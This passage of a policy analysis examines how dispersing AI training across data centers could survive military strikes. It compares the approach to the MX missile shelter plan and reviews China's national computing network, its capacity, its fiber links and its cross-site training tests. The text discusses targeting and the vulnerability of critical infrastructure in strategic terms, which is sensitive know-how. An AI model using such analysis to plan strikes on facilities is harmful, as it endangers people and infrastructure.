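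The developer would probably run out of suitable places before it ran out of money, because each site needs hundreds of megawatts, whereas a missile shelter could go almost anywhere in the desert. The attacker would also gain more from each hit, because a missile shelter was usually empty, while each of the 23 sites would hold about $10 billion of buildings and chips.

#### Could other data centers serve as decoys?

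If eight of the 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database shared a training run, an attacker who didn't know which eight would have to hit all 99 to be sure of stopping it. That is about 12 targets for each data center in the run. The MX plan had 23 shelters for each missile, but the government would have had to pay for the empty ones, while the other 91 data centers earn money doing other work.

A training run is also much easier to move than a missile, since a developer with a recent checkpoint can continue it on any suitable cluster that is free. Keeping a cluster free is difficult, though, because a company can't leave a billion-dollar cluster empty the way the Air Force could leave a missile shelter empty.

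OTA described many telltale signs that could give away the missile's location, which is a reason not to rely on hiding which sites work together. Network operators, cloud staff and contractors could all learn which ones do, and one of them might tell a foreign intelligence service without the developer finding out. The 99 data centers also vary greatly in size, so an attacker could rule out many of them at once.

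Secrecy also increases the value of air defense. Under the MX plan, intercepting one warhead would have forced the attacker to fire 23 more, one for each shelter, because it didn't know which shelter was defended. At a data center known to be part of the run, stopping one salvo forces the attacker to fire only one more. Dispersal also makes defense harder. The Commission noted that targets placed close together need fewer defensive systems, so a country that can afford to protect two sites properly may not be able to protect 23.

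### Where the comparison fails

The MX plan required 100 missiles to survive an attack, so the first thousand shelters would have achieved almost nothing. A training run has no such minimum, because one remaining site can carry on from a recent checkpoint, however slowly. Adding even a second site therefore helps. But a surviving missile can be fired immediately, while a surviving data center needs weeks or months to finish its work. If three of eight sites remain on day 60 of a 100-day run, they need another 107 days to finish, and the attacker can strike again during that time.

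Unlike a surviving missile, a surviving training run also can't be used to retaliate. The threat of retaliation has to come from the country's armed forces, and they pose it whether the run has one site or 23.

The biggest difference between missile shelters and data centers is what limits the attacker. The shelter calculations assumed that Soviet leaders were already willing to start a nuclear war, even though fallout from an attack on the shelters could have killed anywhere from under 5 million to more than 20 million people, by OTA's estimate. Their main limit was therefore the number of warheads. Strikes on remote data centers might kill few people and need only a small part of a major power's arsenal, so the main limit would be fear of the response.

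That fear is reasonable. The Commission considered conventional war between the great powers the most likely way for a nuclear war to begin. Attacking many sites comes much closer to open war than attacking a remote campus, so eight sites may deter an attack in peacetime even though the attacker has more than enough weapons to destroy them. This restraint is much weaker once two countries are already at war, as Russia and Ukraine were when Ukraine struck Yandex.

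## China's national computing network as a dispersed base

China's government has a national plan for where data centers are built, while American companies choose their own sites. Since 2022 it has steered new data centers into eight regions, half of them in poorer provinces with plenty of electricity, and it is now linking them so that customers anywhere can use their chips. Officials cite electricity, regional development and better use of idle chips as reasons for the plan, but having AI chips in eight distant regions could also help China keep training after an attack. However, the best-documented Chinese tests of training across distant sites used only about a thousand chips.

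### Eight hubs and ten clusters

In February 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planner, and three other agencies launched a program called East Data, West Computing. Most of the demand for computing comes from the crowded east, while the west has the land and energy for data centers. The program has eight hubs. Four are in or around big markets: Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, and the cities of Chengdu and Chongqing. The others are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022) describes these four regions as economically backward. Within the hubs, planners marked out ten clusters where companies should concentrate new construction. Each cluster is an area that can hold many data centers.

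Low power and cooling costs make Inner Mongolia attractive for data centers. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that green electricity there costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour and that outside air can cool the servers for nearly ten months a year.

Training is among the easiest work to move west because it does not need instant responses. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) quotes a standards official, Zhang Xianghong, who compares remote surgery to an ambulance in the emergency lane and model training to a delivery truck.

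China had 1,590 exaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. By the end of September 2026, capacity had grown to 2,592 exaflops, according to United Daily News' *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026). That is equivalent to about 2.6 million Nvidia H100s, each of which peaks at about a thousandth of an exaflop at 16-bit precision, the measure Chinese officials use for at least some of these counts. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American sites together have the equivalent of about 4.9 million H100s.

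The official totals are only roughly comparable. The industry ministry (MIIT) reported 2,185 exaflops for the end of June, and the National Data Administration reported 2,450 a month later. Growth of 265 exaflops in July and then only 142 in August and September together seems unlikely, so the two agencies probably count differently.

### Linking the hubs

Local governments and companies built many of the older data centers separately, and officials call the result "computing silos". The national integrated computing network is meant to connect them. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) quotes Gao Wen, director of Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, as saying that "using computing power should be as convenient as using electricity."

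In December 2023 the NDRC and other agencies set targets for the end of 2025, which China Daily's explainer on the plan lists:

- The hub regions should receive at least 60 percent of new computing capacity.
- Signals should take no more than 1 millisecond within a city, 5 within a region and 20 between hubs, at first in demonstration areas.
- New data centers in the hubs should get more than 80 percent of their electricity from green sources.

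The government reports good progress on the first two. At an NDRC briefing in June 2026, spokesperson Li Chao said that 145 trunk cables connected the eight hubs by the end of 2025 and that every province could reach the hubs in under 20 milliseconds (Xinhua, *全国一体化算力网加快建设*, 2026). Wang and Wu report that the hubs held more than 80 percent of the country's AI computing capacity by the end of March.

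Operators also need to know which chips are free. Pengcheng Laboratory runs a platform that monitors data centers across the country. In June 2026 it covered 1,370 exaflops, or 72 percent of the national total at the end of March. By late August it covered 1,450 exaflops, according to Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026), but the national total had grown, and this was 59 percent of the July figure. Another national platform, where providers offer capacity to customers, had 362 exaflops registered by the end of September, about 14 percent of the total.

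Li acknowledged that China still needs breakthroughs in monitoring and scheduling. The government's *算力互联互通行动计划*, a plan for connecting computing resources, calls for linking most public computing capacity under common standards by 2028.

The network mainly sends whole jobs to places with idle chips, which is much easier than splitting one training run among several hubs. It could still help after a strike by showing developers where they might restart a run.

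### Could it carry a frontier run?

China has enough AI chips in total for a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, but apparently not in one place. Astra trained on a little over 100,000 GPUs. If each could do 2.5 petaflops (0.0025 exaflops), which is typical for that generation of GPU, the run used about 250 exaflops, or a tenth of China's total.

In August 2026 China put its first cluster of 100,000 domestic accelerators into service in the city of Zhengzhou, according to HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*. If each chip is half as fast as an H100, the cluster has about 50 exaflops, so matching Astra would take five such clusters. The cluster supports more than 300 kinds of computing task in 26 fields, so it probably doesn't use all its chips for one model. Zhengzhou is also outside the eight hub regions. A China Telecom manager said that training a model with a trillion weights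 on a new cluster of domestic chips in the Guangdong hub would take about half a year instead of a year, while large American runs take a few months. Chinese companies may have bigger clusters that they haven't disclosed.

A training run on weaker chips also needs more power. The H100s that trained Llama 3.1 each drew about 1.7 kilowatts, including a share of the site's equipment. At that rate, 500,000 weaker accelerators would need 850 megawatts. Astra's run probably needed about 200 megawatts.

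#### Different chips in different places

Because of American export controls, Chinese data centers use a mix of imported chips and domestic ones from several makers. In its *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, describes slow network links and differences between chips across regions as growing obstacles.

Using different kinds of chips makes it harder to split a training run because the developer has to adapt the software to each kind and keep the calculations consistent. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that researchers at institutions including Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built for asynchronous training across clusters with different hardware.

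Large domestic clusters at a single site are further along. *云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践* describes a cluster of 18,432 domestic accelerators that could train models with hundreds of billions of weights. The engineers also halved the time to resume from a checkpoint, which would help after a strike as well as an ordinary failure.

#### Link speeds between hubs

Officials state most of their network targets as delays. China's 20-millisecond links are fast enough for training, which depends much more on bandwidth.

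Fewer public figures are available on bandwidth. China Daily's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) reports that Guizhou built the world's first 400G all-optical computing channel. Each wavelength of light in such a system carries 400 gigabits per second, so a pair of fibers with 80 wavelengths, a common number, would carry 32 terabits per second. Under the assumptions used earlier, a synchronous run with 2 trillion weights at two sites 1,000 kilometers apart needs about 130 terabits per second, or four to five such pairs.

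That is a small number of fibers for a trunk cable, but the run would need more than three times Guizhou's total internet bandwidth to other provinces, which Economic Daily (2023) put at 40.9 terabits per second. The developer would therefore need dedicated fiber. If it instead merged the sites' copies of the model every 24 steps, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, it would need about 0.27 terabits per second, less than 1 percent of Guizhou's 2023 bandwidth.

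Pengcheng Laboratory plans a direct optical link of about 1,000 kilometers between Shenzhen and Guizhou. It would use a new fiber with four light paths in one strand, which would raise capacity more than fourfold, according to HK01. If each path carried 32 terabits per second, a single pair of these fibers could almost carry the synchronous run. The laboratory says it aims to move computing work between east and west, and the link would serve many users.

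#### How much capacity is idle

China's industry ministry reported in *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) that the country's data centers were 71.4 percent utilized in mid-2026. If that average held for AI chips, about 625 exaflops would have been free, two and a half times what Astra seems to have used.

Much of that capacity would be hard to use for one training run. The ministry's average covers all kinds of computing, and the free chips are of different models and scattered among sites. Rented chips can also sit idle. Fang Lei, chairman of the cloud company DataCanvas, told China Securities Journal's *从一度电到“一度算力”* (2026) that most customers other than AI developers struggle to use more than 20 percent of their GPUs' capacity on a single application. A company that runs part of the Zhengzhou site claims in Guiyang Daily's *织就算力一张网* (2026) that better scheduling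 across centers raised utilization from below 50 percent to full load. If other operators can do the same, less idle capacity will be available after an attack.

### Chinese tests across distant data centers

China Telecom, a state-owned operator, has announced several tests of training one model at separate sites. In one, it connected 1,024 GPUs over 120 kilometers of existing fiber and trained a model with 175 billion weights, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster* reports that the split run reached over 95 percent of single-site performance, whether it used data parallelism or pipeline parallelism.

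Lei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*, describe what may be the same installation, since it also had 1,024 GPUs at two sites 120 kilometers apart. The researchers, from China Telecom and Huawei, kept the performance loss to 3 percent. They made three changes to the network:

- **Halving and doubling.** To add up gradients, each machine exchanges half of its numbers with a partner, then a quarter with another partner, and so on until each holds the total for a small slice. The machines then reverse the process to share the totals. Engineers can choose the partners so that most exchanges stay inside one data center.
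- **Traffic control for each server.** The network adjusts how much each server sends, so that no single one floods the long link.
- **Priority for critical packets.** The equipment forwards the most urgent data first.

They call this the first production deployment of training across data centers, which overlooks Google's work on Gemini Ultra in 2023.

China Telecom has also tested a longer link. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* describes a trial with 1,024 GPUs, 500 kilometers of installed fiber and a model with 177 billion weights. The operator calls its technology lossless, meaning the network avoids dropping data that the chips would have to resend.

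Distance makes this harder. When a switch runs out of room and tells the sender to pause, it must still store everything that arrives before the pause takes effect:

storage needed = bandwidth × time for a signal to travel there and back

A switch needs a 500-megabyte buffer for one 800-gigabit-per-second channel over 500 kilometers, where the round trip takes 5 milliseconds. Over one kilometer on a campus, it needs only one megabyte.

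These results are comparable to Nvidia's test between Chicago and Virginia, which used three times as many GPUs over twice the distance. None of the Chinese tests comes close to frontier scale, since 1,024 GPUs are about a hundredth of the number that trained Astra. Two sites 120 kilometers apart would usually be in the same hub region. The 500-kilometer test is more relevant to links between neighboring hubs, but many hubs are over 1,000 kilometers apart. China Telecom doesn't appear to have tested what happens when one site is lost during a run.

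### What the planners want from dispersal

The main official reasons for the network are economic. The 2021 plan for the computing hubs calls for a sensible distribution of data centers, a balance between supply and demand, lower energy use and more domestic technology. It also warns against a disorderly rush to build. Later plans add the goals of cheaper computing for small companies and better coordination with the power grid.

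Much of the policy aims to concentrate computing capacity. Guo Mingjun, who works on the computing economy at a research center under the NDRC, told Wang and Wu that the objective is large-scale, concentrated development inside the hubs. The policy spreads capacity westward but gathers it into fewer areas than if every province built its own data centers. A planner concerned mainly with missile strikes might have preferred data centers scattered across the provinces, although a cluster can still hold many separate buildings.

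Chinese researchers also give reasons other than protection from attack for training AI across distant sites. In *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, a white paper by Purple Mountain Laboratories and its partners, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2025) write that interest in such training usually stems from the size of future models. Training a model with trillions of weights might take 100,000 chips, and putting them all in one cluster would cause technical and energy problems. In *Development of Data and Computing Convergent Network*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend large-scale cooperation among computing centers to overcome the shortage of computing power at single sites.

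A few official and company statements do touch on resilience:

| Source | What it covers |
|---|---|
| China Telecom's cloud division, 2022 | Data centers in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou as national bases for backup copies |
| MIIT action plan, 2023 | Safety and reliability as general qualities of computing infrastructure |
| Zhong Zhihong, MIIT's chief engineer, 2026 | "Resilient" transmission channels between sites |

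China Telecom's *东数西算加快云网与数据融合* (2022) comes closest to planning for disaster, because an inland copy would survive the loss of a coastal data center, but it doesn't mention war. The word "resilient" in China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) refers to links, which can fail for many ordinary reasons. Economic Daily presents distance as a risk, quoting Qi Xiangdong, chair of the security company QiAnXin, on the danger of sending data over long distances and storing it far away.

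No Chinese official appears to have publicly named protection from attack as a purpose of the network, but this is weak evidence about military planning because governments keep such planning secret. In the Third Front campaign, which began in 1964, China built factories in interior provinces, including Guizhou and Gansu, partly because it feared attack by the United States or the Soviet Union. But cheap power is enough to explain why data centers are going to the same provinces now.

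### China and the United States compared

The two countries' networks look similar on a map and differ in most other ways.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sites | 52 with over 10,000 accelerators each | Two above a gigawatt, three more above 600 megawatts |
| Distance apart | About 300 to 1,800 km between hub clusters | About 350 to 1,750 km between the five largest sites |
| Links | Over 70 corridors for many users | Private networks, with up to 400 terabits per second at Microsoft |
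| Longest test with a published distance | 1,024 chips, 500 km | 3,072 chips, about 1,000 km |
| Share of national AI capacity at the largest site | About 2 percent | About 5 percent |

The two countries' figures for large sites use very different thresholds. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* reports 52 such sites in China. At the power per chip assumed above, 10,000 accelerators need only 17 megawatts, so many of those sites could be too small to show up in public satellite tracking.

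The shares in the last row are rough. China's share is the estimated 50 exaflops at Zhengzhou, the largest announced cluster of domestic chips, divided by the national total. The American share is based on Colossus 2, which has 8 percent of the power in Epoch AI's database. Because the database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI capacity, Colossus 2 has nearly 4 percent of the world total. If the United States has three-quarters of the world's capacity, that is about 5 percent of the American total.

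Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has about 120 exaflops of AI computing, or about 7.5 percent of the national total at the end of 2025, based on the figures in Lian (2026). Those chips are spread over several data centers, but an attack on the local grid might affect many of them at once.

The leading American clusters had reached 100,000 GPUs by September 2024, according to *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024). China announced its first domestic cluster of that size two years later, with slower chips. American developers control their campuses and much of the fiber between them, so one company can dedicate a link to a training run. A Chinese developer might have to share a public corridor, though the government could give it priority.

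China may be moving toward bigger campuses too. Envision's site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, which opened in August 2026, is supposed to reach 2 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. If its chips were as efficient as the H100s that trained Llama 3.1, the finished site would have about 1,170 exaflops, or 12 percent of the industry ministry's national target of 9,800 for 2030. China Mobile is also building gigawatt parks. A developer with access to one could train a model of Astra's size there without using the network.

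Until then, a Chinese run of that size would probably have to use several sites. If it used five equal clusters like Zhengzhou's and lost one on day 60 of a 100-day run, the other four would finish ten days late, as long as the software could continue without the lost site.
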